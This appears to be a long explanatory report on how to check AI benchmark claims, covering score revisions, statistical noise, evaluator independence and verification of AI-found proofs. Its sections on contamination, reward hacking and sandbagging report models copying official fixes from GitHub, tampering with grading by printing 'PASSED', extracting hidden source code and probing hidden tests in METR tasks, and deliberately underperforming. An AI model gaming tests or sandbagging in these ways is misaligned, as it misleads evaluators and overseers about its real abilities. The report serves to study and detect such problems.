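| Claude Fable 5.1, HealthBench Professional | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, HealthBench Professional | 54.5% | 56.4% | 56.4% |

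OpenAI had also taken the post down and put it back up. It gave Forlini two different technical explanations, then said that it couldn't disclose the reason but that it was unrelated to the scores. A spokesperson said that most evaluations have "noise within a few percentage points" depending on the model version, the harness and the run, and that OpenAI had made fixes so that the scores were its best estimates.

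This is plausible for some of the changes. The FrontierMath percentages match, to within rounding, scores on a set of 41 problems, where 32 correct answers make 78% and 36 make 87.8%. If that was the set, Fable 5.1 would have lost and regained four problems, which can happen between two runs. The change still mattered to anyone reading the post that evening, because Astra led Fable 5.1 by almost 20 points in that version and leads by about 10 now.

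The ExploitBench figure changed because the settings were different. OpenAI told Forlini that the 11.5% came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy. The post now gives the 5.5% again, so readers have both figures, and says the turn limit makes the lower one artificially low.

Nobody outside OpenAI can judge the change in the hallucination rate. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that Astra's system card gives "barely any details about the evaluation", not even the number of test items. A drop from 4.2% to 2% could be a difference of about one item on a 50-item test or about 100 items on a 5,000-item test, and only the first would be ordinary noise. Reuel and Hardy also raised the possibility of "benchmaxxing", or re-running a test under different conditions until the score looks good, which they said a company could do very quickly.

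The record only partly supports that suspicion. Several changes made Astra look better, but OpenAI reversed most of them, and both changes on HealthBench Professional favored Anthropic. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, wasn't surprised that scores moved so close to a launch, because the model, its settings and the grading are often still changing at that point. He would like companies to report what changed in the test whenever they revise a score. OpenAI already does something like this in the change log of Astra's system card, which, for example, records the HealthBench correction of September 22.

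A draft that OpenAI sent to journalists before the launch gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, but the published post gives 99.9%. In the foundation's table, 98.6% is the adapter score at max effort and 99.9% is the score at high effort. OpenAI's stated rule is to report the best score at any effort setting, which is probably why it changed the figure.

### An index that changed the day after

Independent evaluators revise their numbers too. At launch, Astra scored 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, well behind Fable 5.1 and barely ahead of Sol, at 60.9. OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* records Artificial Analysis's first verdict of "similar performance" to Sol at a higher price. The next day Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 4.2 of the index, which put Astra four points ahead of Sol. By September 9, under version 4.3, Astra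 had 53 points, level with Fable 5.1 and six ahead of Sol.

The index's tests changed between versions, while the models stayed the same. Version 4.2 dropped GPQA Diamond as saturated and added two tests of office work with long documents and large collections of files. Version 4.3 replaced Terminal-Bench 2.1 with the harder Terminal-Bench 4.0, on which Astra leads Sol by 19.2 points. Terminal-Bench makes up a tenth of the index, so that lead accounts for 1.9 of the six points between the two models.

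The revisions came at an awkward time, but Artificial Analysis had good reasons for them. It had planned them for months and held them back to keep the index stable during a run of launches. They raised the weight of tests with private questions or answers from 20% to 45%, which makes it harder for developers to tune their models for the index. Fable 5.1 still led in version 4.2, so the first revision didn't put OpenAI first.

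An index score means little without the index's version number. Raschka notes that the index had reached version 5.0 by November 1, and a later page from Artificial Analysis gives Astra 57 points. A reader who saw 61, 53 and 57 in three articles might think the model had got worse and then partly recovered.

The individual tests are more informative. Astra scored about 90 points higher than Sol on AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects, and about 45 points lower on GDPval-AA, a test of tasks from 44 occupations. Both use Elo ratings, which come from head-to-head comparisons, as in chess. Astra took 24 turns per task on GDPval-AA, compared with Sol's 45, so it may have been stopping too early. Artificial Analysis also found that Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, down from Sol's 92%. This rate is the share of questions a model answers wrongly instead of declining to answer, among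 those it fails to answer correctly. OpenAI's test showed a fall from 12.2% to 4.2%. Astra hallucinated less in both tests, but they measure such different things that neither can serve as a re-run of the other.

### How much of a difference is chance

Even with every setting identical, two runs will seldom give the same score. The standard error is the usual measure of how far a score would typically stray by chance. For a test with n questions and a share p of correct answers, it is:

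standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

GPT-5 got 84.5% on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, so the standard error is √(0.845 × 0.155 / 198) ≈ 0.026, or 2.6 percentage points. A score falls within two standard errors of the value it estimates about 95% of the time, which gives a range here of roughly 79% to 90%. Halving the standard error would take four times as many questions.

The formula treats the 198 questions as a random sample from all the similar questions that the authors could have written. A model's score then varies for two reasons. Another sample of questions might have suited it better or worse, and on some questions it gives the right answer only some of the time. Running the same test repeatedly reduces only the second kind of variation:

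standard error = √((B + W / K) / n)

Here K is the number of runs, B is how much the model's success rate varies from question to question, and W is how much, on average, its answers to the same question vary between runs. If a model gets the same 167 questions right and the same 31 wrong on every run, W is zero, and a hundred runs are no more informative than one.

Epoch AI runs GPQA Diamond 16 times for most models. If it did so for GPT-5, its published standard error of 2.2 points implies that B is about 0.094 and W about 0.037. More runs would barely reduce this error, which would still be about 2.2 points with an infinite number of runs. On the same figures, a single run's score would typically differ from the model's long-run average on these questions by about 1.4 points (√(0.037 / 198)).

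The best of several runs is a biased estimate. If a developer runs a test six times and the scores have a standard deviation of 1.4 points, the highest will be on average about 1.8 points above the true average. OpenAI's rule of reporting the highest score at any effort setting has a similar effect when the settings perform about equally well. Astra's six adapter scores on ARC-AGI-3 range from 96.7% to 99.9%, and some of that range is surely luck. The foundation bases each score on one run rather than an average, probably mainly because of cost. Its policy caps a run at $10,000, and each of Astra's runs cost more than that.

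When two models take the same test, a paired comparison can detect smaller differences. Suppose model A answers 168 of the 198 questions correctly and model B answers 158, a gap of 5.1 points. If the models had taken separate tests, the standard error of the gap would be about 3.8 points, and the gap could well be chance. But they answered the same questions, so the ones that both got right or both got wrong don't help to separate them. Suppose that only A was right on 14 questions and only B on 4. The standard error of the gap is then:

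√(14 + 4 − (14 − 4)² / 198) / 198 ≈ 0.021

That is 2.1 points, and the gap is now 2.4 standard errors, which would be unusual if the models were equally good. The calculation requires the result for every question, but a launch post gives only totals. The ARC Prize Foundation is more helpful, since it publishes replays of individual games.

### Epoch AI's check of eight GPQA scores

Epoch AI used the standard error to test whether developers exaggerate their scores. For each developer, it took the best model it had tested on GPQA Diamond and compared its own score with the developer's published one. The last column below, calculated from Epoch AI's figures, gives the range of true differences reasonably compatible with each result (a 90% confidence interval).

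| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Standard error | Difference | Compatible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | 2.2 | +1.2 | −2.4 to +4.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | 3.2 | +1.7 | −3.6 to +7.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | 3.2 | −0.2 | −5.5 to +5.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | 2.8 | +2.8 | −1.8 to +7.4 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | 2.0 | +0.5 | −2.8 to +3.8 |
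| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | 2.6 | +1.6 | −2.7 to +5.9 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | 2.7 | +0.4 | −4.0 to +4.8 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | 2.7 | −2.7 | −7.1 to +1.7 |

Epoch AI divided each difference between a published score and its own by the standard error. A result above 1.96 or below -1.96 would have counted as significant, meaning chance alone would produce it less than 5% of the time. The largest result was 1.0. Epoch AI concluded that the published scores are consistent with its own and that systematic exaggeration is probably rare.

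The figures are reassuring, but they don't show that the scores are equal, because the test could have missed a small difference. With a standard error of 2.2 points, only a gap of more than 4.3 points counts as significant. If a developer had inflated its score by 3 points, this test would have detected it only about 27% of the time.

Showing that two scores are practically equal requires an equivalence test. The evaluator first decides how large a difference would matter, then checks whether the whole range of differences compatible with the data lies within that limit. Only GPT-5, Grok 4 and Qwen 3 pass with a limit of 5 points, and none pass with a limit of 3 points, which is often the gap between first and second place on launch-day charts.

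Epoch AI's test is also less sensitive than it could have been. Most of its standard error comes from the choice of questions, but the developers and Epoch AI used the same 198, so the relevant noise is the smaller variation between runs. Llama 4 Maverick has the largest gap, at 2.8 points. If Epoch AI ran it 16 times, the score from a single run should vary by about 1.9 points. The gap would then be unremarkable if Meta ran the test once, but very unlikely to be chance if Meta also averaged 16 runs. Even then, a different prompt could explain the gap, so it wouldn't prove that Meta exaggerated.

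The direction of the differences is a little suspicious as well. Mistral never published a GPQA score for its model, so Epoch AI used an outside evaluator's figure that the company had endorsed. For the other seven models, the developers' scores are 1.1 points higher than Epoch AI's on average, and six of the seven are higher. If each score were equally likely to be higher or lower, at least six would be higher about 6% of the time, so this might be chance. It might also be the small advantage one would expect if developers choose favorable settings or report their better runs.

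At least one published score has clearly failed to reproduce. Anthropic published 65% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, but Epoch AI measured 55%, with a margin of 3 points. Newer scores agree more closely. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists Astra at 96.1% at max effort and 96.3% one setting lower, and OpenAI published 96.0%. But a model at 96% misses only about eight questions, so its developer has little room to exaggerate the score.

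*How We Built This* describes a larger comparison of developers' scores with independent ones as of March 2026, and reports an average gap of only 0.2 points in the developers' favor. The comparison had enough data for just 15 benchmarks, and its makers list 27 problems with their method, including relying on language models to decide which scores are comparable. An average close to zero can also hide large gaps in both directions. Even perfect agreement wouldn't reveal that a model had memorized the GPQA answers during training, because the model would score just as well for an independent evaluator as for its developer.

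## Finding false scores and judging who did the checking

Memorized answers are one of five problems that can survive a flawless re-run. OpenAI describes all five in its guidance for outside evaluators and advises them to review samples for such problems in every assessment. Some raise a score and others lower it:

| Problem | Effect on the score | Sign in the record | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|---|
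| Contamination: the model saw the answers in training or found them during the test | Raises it | Details that the task never mentioned, or visits to a site that has the answers | Ask the model to recall the task, use new or private tasks, block the internet |
| Reward hacking: the model gets credit by a shortcut | Raises it | A successful run in which the agent read hidden tests or tampered with the grader | Read the logs of successful runs, grade on a clean computer |
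| Broken tasks: the instructions or the grading are faulty | Usually lowers it, sometimes raises it | Good solutions fail, or every model fails the same task | Have an expert solve the task from the instructions alone |
| Refusals: the model declines to answer | Lowers it | Apologies, warnings or empty answers | Count them, repeat the test without safeguards |
| Sandbagging: the model underperforms on purpose | Lowers it | Reasoning about the test and what a high score would lead to | Compare runs with and without a reason to do badly |

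A developer can dispute a score it dislikes by blaming broken tasks, and a rival can dispute one by blaming contamination. Settling these disputes usually requires logs of individual runs, which developers seldom include in launch posts.

### Leaked answers

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from the histories of 12 open-source Python projects. For each task, the model gets a bug report and the code from before the repair, and has to write a fix that passes hidden tests. OpenAI assembled the set in 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 candidate tasks, and it became a standard part of model launches. But the projects are public, and many developers train their models on such code, so the models may already have seen the original fixes.

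OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February and gave its evidence in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, from the web framework Django, the hidden tests required a parameter called edit_only that wasn't in the instructions. GPT-5.2's private reasoning shows that it had memorized the parameter from a later version of Django.

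OpenAI then had GPT-5 question Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and a chat version of GPT-5.2 about every task. GPT-5 had the official fix and 15 turns to get details from the other model. A judge model rated how much task-specific information the other model revealed, and a second judge checked the strongest cases for whether GPT-5 had revealed too much itself. All three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task text for some tasks. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash produced the fix, including the line numbers.

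This is strong evidence that the models were trained on some of the answers, but it doesn't show how many points they gained as a result, because a model may have memorized a fix that it could have worked out anyway. OpenAI also reports that models are more likely to solve tasks that were in their training data, but doesn't say by how much.

Comparing a model's performance on a benchmark with its performance on outside material helps separate memory from skill. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Liang and colleagues in which models could recall the paths of files in SWE-bench up to 76% of the time, compared with up to 53% for files from elsewhere. The gap hints at memorization, but the 76% alone does not, since a good programmer can often guess where a bug is. *Cross-Context Verification* proposes giving a model the same task in several separate sessions. A memorized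 solution should come back the same each time, while one the model works out should vary. This should work better for long solutions than for one-line fixes, which may have only one sensible form.

An agent can also look up the answers during the test. SWE-Bench Pro, the successor that OpenAI recommended in February, has 731 public tasks. While revising it, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, found that a leading model had copied the official fix from the code-sharing site GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When the researchers blocked GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. The other 114 amount to about 16 percentage points on the full set. Still, the model could do about two thirds of the copied tasks without copying, so an agent that cheats on a task may still be able to do it.

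Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because models were copying solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

### Broken tasks

In the same February post, OpenAI reported an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 82 tasks, which is 59.4% of those audited and 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 tasks. Because o3 solved those reliably, their tests evidently accept correct solutions, but some may also accept wrong ones.

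In 49 of the 82 tasks, the tests required details that the instructions didn't mention. To pass one task from the code-checking tool Pylint, a solution had to contain a function called get_annotation, a name that a programmer would have had to guess. In another 26, the tests checked work that the instructions didn't ask for. The instructions for a task from the mathematics library SymPy describe one bug, but the tests check fixes for three. The other seven tasks had various faults.

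If all 82 tasks were impossible without inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%. A score of 95% would then have been a reason to suspect contamination, because a model that has memorized the original fix can reproduce the function names that the tests expect.

SWE-Bench Pro had the same weakness. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the company's recommendation of it. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. AI agents working with a researcher confirmed that 200 of these were broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while human engineers, with five reviewing each task, put the number at 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the top model passed broken tasks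 making up at least a tenth of the benchmark, either because the tests were lax or because the model guessed or knew what they required.

Dan and colleagues, who work at Scale AI and Reflection AI, repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks (66%), of which they removed 89. That share is more than twice OpenAI's estimate, but it includes 223 tasks in which they changed only the grading files, for instance to stop unrelated tests from running. By their classification, 403 of the 480 tasks had faults of a kind that makes correct solutions fail, and 56 had faults that made the task too easy. In one of these 56, the agent had to build a temporary data store, and a version that never stored anything passed.

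To check a repaired instruction, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the official fix had to solve the task from the new text. On the 642 tasks that remain, Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4% and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 99.1%. Newer models account for part of the rise from 80.3%, but flaws in the benchmark probably caused many of the earlier failures. The corrected benchmark can no longer separate the leading models, so the researchers also report results on 51 hard tasks, where scores range from 52.9% to 98.0%.

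Other researchers have stopped taking tasks from old bug reports. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), working engineers wrote 100 new tasks. This costs more, but the official solution isn't already on GitHub when the test begins. For existing benchmarks, Ganhotra asks every leaderboard to publish an audit trail in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026), with audit results, any hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaks, and a second score on a cleaner subset of the tasks. The second score is probably the most useful to a buyer because it shows how much the faulty tasks affect the result.

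### Reward hacking and METR's correction

An agent can also attack the grading. The original SWE-Bench Pro harness graded each solution on the computer the agent had just used. Dan and colleagues showed that a scripted agent could get full marks by replacing the Python program with one that printed "PASSED", without touching the code it was supposed to fix. Their new version of the harness copies the agent's changes to a fresh computer and grades them there.

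METR's test of GPT-5.4 shows how much reward hacking can distort a result. METR uses keywords, language models and manual searches to find suspicious runs in its logs, and several people then review those runs. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's 50% time horizon at roughly 13 hours. The reviewers found that some of the model's successes came from reward hacking. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours, according to OpenAI.

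Relatively few bad runs can halve a time horizon. If the odds of success halve whenever a task gets twice as long, a model with a 13-hour horizon succeeds on 62% of eight-hour tasks, and one with a 6-hour horizon succeeds on 43%. Rescoring about three in ten of the first model's successes at that length as failures would lower its rate to 43%. The same change in horizon lowers the success rate on one-hour tasks only from 93% to 86%. METR estimated in January that horizons double about every 131 days, so a correction from 13 hours to 6 equals nearly five months of progress.

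The next case was harder to correct. In June, METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested in its standard harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it planted code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. The time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored such runs:

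| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

None of these methods is clearly right. Counting cheating runs as failures assumes that the model couldn't have done the task honestly, and the SWE-Bench Pro result suggests that this is often false. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, which matter most for measuring a long horizon. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for cheating. For a capability claim, counting them as failures is the most sensible method because it credits only what the model demonstrated, but the result is then closer to a lower bound than to a best estimate.

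METR didn't consider any of the three numbers robust. It concluded instead from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that Sol was not far ahead of other models. OpenAI, the developer, had supplied those benchmark scores, so the outside evaluator relied partly on the developer's own figures. METR also suspects that the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often a model cheats. If so, two evaluators could honestly find different cheating rates.

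### Refusals and deliberate underperformance

Whether refusals should count against a model depends on the claim. A buyer who wants a model to answer chemistry questions is right to count a refusal as a failure, but a refusal doesn't show a researcher how much chemistry the model knows. OpenAI asks evaluators to report how many samples were affected by refusals. Developers can also provide a version without the usual safeguards, as OpenAI did when METR tested Sol.

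Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging by giving it reasons to think that a high score might block its release or lead developers to remove some of its abilities. The model still answered almost every question correctly, though in 52% of the samples its reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test.

### FrontierMath and Llama 4

Someone has to look for these problems and be free to report them. Readers can better judge whether an evaluator could do both by asking who paid for the test, who had seen the questions, who could stop publication, and whether the tested model was the one people can use.

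FrontierMath raised all four in its first months. Epoch AI built it from new, unpublished mathematics problems so that no model could have seen them in training. Earlier models had scored below 2%, but in December 2024 OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored just over 25%. A month later, Meyer (2025) reported in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to much of it. Epoch AI's contract with OpenAI had barred it from disclosing the funding until the day OpenAI announced o3's score. The story came out because a contractor complained on LessWrong that the mathematicians who contributed problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role.

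Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologized. He said that OpenAI had a large share of the problems and solutions but had agreed verbally not to train on them. Outsiders had no way to verify that. Epoch AI had also kept back a hold-out set of problems that OpenAI had never seen. If a model does much worse on the hold-out set than on equally hard problems that its developer has seen, the developer's access has probably helped the model.

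When Epoch AI tested the released o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%. The gap doesn't prove that OpenAI had trained on the problems. OpenAI had probably let the model use more computation in its own test, the two tests covered different sets of problems, and the released o3 was not the version demonstrated in December. But most people who had heard the 25% figure would have expected the released model to score close to that.

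The dispute over Llama 4 was mainly about the fourth question. In April 2025, Meta announced that its Llama 4 Maverick had reached second place on LMArena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Meta had tuned the version it entered for conversation. Its announcement called that version experimental, but people who downloaded Maverick got a different model, which later ranked around 32nd. LMArena said Meta should have made the difference clearer, and it tightened its own rules.

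### What evaluators have changed since

Evaluators now do more to keep their questions from developers. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to test Claude Fable 5 for this reason, and Artificial Analysis now gives private tests more weight in its index. The foundation also names the harness beside each score, which makes a gap like the one between the two versions of o3 easier to explain.

Some evaluators also disclose the terms of their access. METR (2026) opened its September summary on Claude Mythos 5.1 with a note on independence. Anthropic didn't pay for the work. METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It had ten working days of access and ran only a few tests of its own.

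METR discloses in its note on GPT-5.6 Sol that it had signed a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve the note. They had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR says it changed no conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

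These notes let readers answer questions that nobody could have answered about FrontierMath in December 2024, though they don't make the evaluations independent. For instance, readers can see that METR's summary on Mythos is mostly an expert reading of Anthropic's own data, which is useful, but less useful than 212 benchmark scores from an outsider would be.

### How often a second party reports a score

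Most scores don't have a second source at all. For *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), published in June, researchers collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Three of their percentages are striking, and each has a different denominator:

| Finding | Share | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Only one party reported a result | 98.2% | 49,865 pairs of a model and a benchmark |
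| At least one basic setting needed to repeat the test is missing | 96.5% | 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a metric |
| Scores from different organizations diverge by more than 5% | 51.9% | 181 groups with results from several organizations |

Although 98.2% of the results have only one source, that source is often an independent leaderboard rather than the developer. Developers are the only source most often for agentic benchmarks (15.1%) and hardly ever for safety benchmarks (0.8%). The collection also includes thousands of models that few people have reason to test twice, so second reports are probably more common for the leading models.

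For the second figure, the researchers looked for a short list of settings. Every test needs the temperature, which controls the randomness of the answers, and the maximum length of an answer. Agentic tests also need a description of the harness, the plan for the test and its limits. The list leaves out the hardware and the random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices), so even a complete entry might not be enough to repeat a test exactly. A blank field can also mean that the researchers' software missed a published setting. For 180 pairs with results from both developers and outsiders, the developers' entries had none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' entries had 16.6% of them on average.

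The 51.9% figure is the most likely to mislead. It represents 94 of 181 groups, or about 0.2% of all the combinations in the collection. Reuel and colleagues also report that only 7.2% of the pairs with more than one reporting party show a gap above 5%, but presumably most of these roughly 900 pairs have no metric that two organizations both used, so their scores couldn't be compared. When two organizations do report the same metric, a gap of more than 5% is about as likely as not, but this doesn't mean that half of all published scores are unreliable.

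Scores agreed much more closely in Epoch AI's comparison of eight GPQA scores, where the largest gap was 2.8 points, but Epoch AI had carefully run one well-understood test, while this collection mixes harnesses, settings and dates. The 5% threshold also makes no allowance for chance. On a test with 66 tasks, such as Terminal-Bench 4.0, a difference of four tasks exceeds it. The 94 gaps are therefore evidence that the scores are hard to compare, not that developers exaggerated, especially since the figure doesn't show whose scores were higher.

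### Four levels of assurance

More re-runs would help with missing second reports but not with problems that only insiders can see. An outsider who pays for ordinary access can't inspect the training data for leaked answers, and usually can't read the model's full reasoning. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors get such access and that they state how much confidence their conclusions deserve. They define four levels, with costs that they call loose estimates:

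| Level | Time and cost | Access | Can detect | Can't detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of the model through an API, with reasoning, and some private documents | Abilities that standard tests bring out, glaring gaps in documentation | Abilities that take sophisticated elicitation, intentional concealment |
| 2: moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Some of the model's internals, samples of training and test logs, staff interviews | Cherry-picked results, gaps between policy and practice | Problems outside the sampled areas, sophisticated fraud |
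| 3: high | Years, several million dollars a year | Full access to models, training data and decisions | Most concealment, large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4: very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Everything in level 3, plus hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, even small hidden training runs | Completely new ways of evading the checks |

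The proposal covers claims about safety and security, not benefits, but its second level would also suit capability claims. At that level, auditors repeat a sample of the company's internal tests, which could have exposed a selective launch table. They also confirm that the model they examined is the one customers get, which could have exposed the Llama 4 substitution. METR's work on Mythos 5.1 is closer to the first level, where auditors largely take the company's word.

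Only the first level was achievable in January, when the proposal came out. Brundage and his co-authors expected the second to become possible by the middle of 2026, and the third and fourth in 2027 at the earliest, if companies and governments invested enough. Another obstacle is that an audit lasting several months may end after the developer has replaced the model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.1 within about ten weeks. Several of the co-authors work for organizations that could carry out these audits, including METR and Apollo Research. That is a reason to want independent cost estimates, though it doesn't make the levels wrong.

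### Access and independence

Deeper access usually makes an evaluator more dependent on the developer. An evaluator who buys ordinary access can generally publish whatever it finds, but it sees only what other customers see, including the model's refusals. METR could read GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning and test it without safeguards, and in return it accepted OpenAI's right to review its post. A developer can also decline to renew access after a harsh report, so even an evaluator with no contractual restrictions has a reason to soften its criticism.

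The public may also see little of what evaluators find through deep access. A METR study from November found that AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic, but Newsroom America describes the study as heavily redacted. Readers have to trust METR's judgment on the parts they can't see.

Brundage and colleagues suggest several ways to make auditors who are given access less dependent on the companies they audit. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and wait for a set period before moving between audit work and the industry. Standard contracts would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. At the third level, someone other than the audited company would pay, and an oversight body would receive the unredacted report. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would count that against it, as financial auditors already do.

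An evaluator could run private questions on a private model inside a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer, without the developer seeing the questions or the evaluator copying the model. This would remove the objection that kept the ARC Prize Foundation from testing Fable 5. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tried the approach, but as of January only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

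Most claims about ordinary abilities can be checked without such deep access. An evaluator with unpublished questions, a paid account and no contract with the developer can check whether a model fixes bugs or fills in expense forms. The evaluator can't rule out every hidden flaw, but it can test the same product that customers use and publish a bad result without asking permission.

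## Checking claims of mathematical and scientific discovery

Unlike an evaluator's unpublished test questions, an open problem has no answer key. When a developer announces that its model has solved one, outsiders have to find out whether the result is correct, whether it is new, how much of the work the model did, and whether the result matters. Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others. For example, a correct proof may repeat one that someone published decades ago.

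### Is the result correct?

In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced in a casual post on X that the Jacobian conjecture was false. He had found a counterexample with Claude Fable 5, as Monash Lens recounts in *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. The conjecture concerns maps that turn one list of numbers into another using polynomial formulas. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches space around each point. If this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map can be reversed near any point. According to the conjecture, a single polynomial map would then reverse it everywhere.

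Alpöge's map turns three numbers x, y and z into these three:

(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. Anyone can check this by hand. For example, the third output for the second input is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. A short calculation also shows that the determinant is constant, equal to −2 everywhere. Finding the map was much harder than checking it. The mathematician Terence Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, that about 1,300 coefficients of the determinant have to vanish. A map of this degree has only 360 coefficients to adjust, so a blind search would almost certainly have failed.

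Checking the disproof of the unit distance conjecture required specialists. In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, for some fixed δ > 0, which is more than the conjecture allows. The model's proof is written in ordinary mathematical prose and uses algebraic number theory, a field that few geometers know well. OpenAI's Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney asked Daniel Litt to check it because he knew the relevant theory, and he was soon convinced. He and eight other mathematicians then published a companion paper (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*).

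Timothy Gowers, one of the nine people named, writes that he lacks the background in number theory to assess the proof in detail, so the nine names don't amount to nine independent checks. The group also rebuilt the argument in a simpler and more general form. This is better evidence that the proof is correct, because a proof that doesn't work is hard to rebuild this way and because the new version is short enough for any number theorist to read.

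Alpöge announced on November 20 that Anthropic's models had proved the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a famous statement with consequences for how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The proof fills 17.4 million lines of code, according to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026). Reading it at one line per second, without sleeping, would take about 200 days.

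The code is in Lean, a proof assistant. Every definition, statement and proof is written in Lean's formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules. If any step fails, Lean rejects the proof. Nobody therefore has to trust the model or read all 17.4 million lines, but someone still has to read the final theorem and the definitions it uses, because the kernel can't check whether the formal statement is the one mathematicians care about.

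A mistake in the formal statement can make a hard problem trivial. Suppose someone formalizing the unit distance problem forgets to require that the points be distinct. A model could then place half of the n points at one location and the other half one unit away at another, giving n²/4 pairs one unit apart. Lean would accept this as a disproof of the formal conjecture, and the proof would be valid, but it would not settle Erdős's question.

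In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the Jacobian counterexample in Isabelle, another proof assistant. To guard against such slips, they proved that the formal entries in the determinant are the partial derivatives a mathematician would expect. They also proved that the map has no polynomial inverse, and extended the counterexample to every higher dimension by adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged. They make no claim about two dimensions, where the conjecture is still open.

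Proof assistants can have bugs. Aaronson, a computer scientist, notes that past bugs in Lean's kernel allowed proofs that 0 = 1, and he thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could exploit such flaws, though he sees no sign of this. So far, no AI result with a Lean certificate has needed to be retracted, but several without one have. Using a second, independently written checker lowers the risk further. The Jacobian counterexample was checked this way within a day, since other people had already checked it in Lean.

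The strongest evidence that a proof is correct is a machine check together with experts who understand the proof. The proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which limits how much faster quantum computers can be on certain problems, has both. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) gives these as his two reasons for believing the proof, which he had not yet understood himself. Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026) had already explained it in four main steps and related each step to earlier work in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*. Neither Physical Superintelligence, the startup behind the proof, nor Anthropic paid them.

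| Result | What there was to check | Who or what checked it | What was left for people to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian counterexample, July | A formula | Anyone with algebra software, Lean, Isabelle | Explain why it works |
| Unit distance disproof, May | A proof in prose | Mathematicians who knew the number theory | Confirm every step |
| Aaronson–Ambainis proof, November | A proof in prose and in Lean | Lean and outside experts | Confirm the formal statement |
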